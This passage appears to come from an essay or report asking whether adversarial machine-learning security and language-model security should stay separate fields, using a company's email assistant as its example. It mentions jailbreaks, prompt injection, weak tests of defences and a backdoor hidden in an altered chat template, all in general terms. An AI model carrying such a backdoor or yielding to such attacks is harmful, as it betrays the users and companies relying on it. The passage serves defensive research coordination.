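Some of the separation may be sensible specialisation. Guaranteeing that a classifier recognises stop signs requires optimisation, geometry and a good understanding of cameras, while protecting an email assistant requires an understanding of permissions, browsers and how companies share documents. Few people can master all of this, and a course that covered it all would have less time for each part. A company that runs only a spam filter would also gain little from the latest research on jailbreaks.

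Specialists can learn from each other without merging into one field. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register new attacks on machine learning in MITRE's existing framework, so that security analysts could see them next to ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue now largely serves this purpose for both classical and generative systems. Evtimov and colleagues also wanted machine-learning researchers to borrow methods from systems security.

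Specialisation makes it easier to miss attacks that cross the boundary between the two fields. A backdoor specialist may look only at a model's weights, and a prompt-injection specialist only at its inputs, so both could overlook an altered chat template. Researchers in separate fields can also repeat each other's mistakes, as happened with the weak tests of language-model defences.

A full merger seems unnecessary for researchers, as long as people who test defences know the other field's mistakes. Companies have a stronger reason to merge the work, because an attacker can use whichever part of the system nobody is watching. The boiler company should make someone responsible for the whole assistant, from the download of the model to the emails it sends, though that person doesn't need to be able to do everything.
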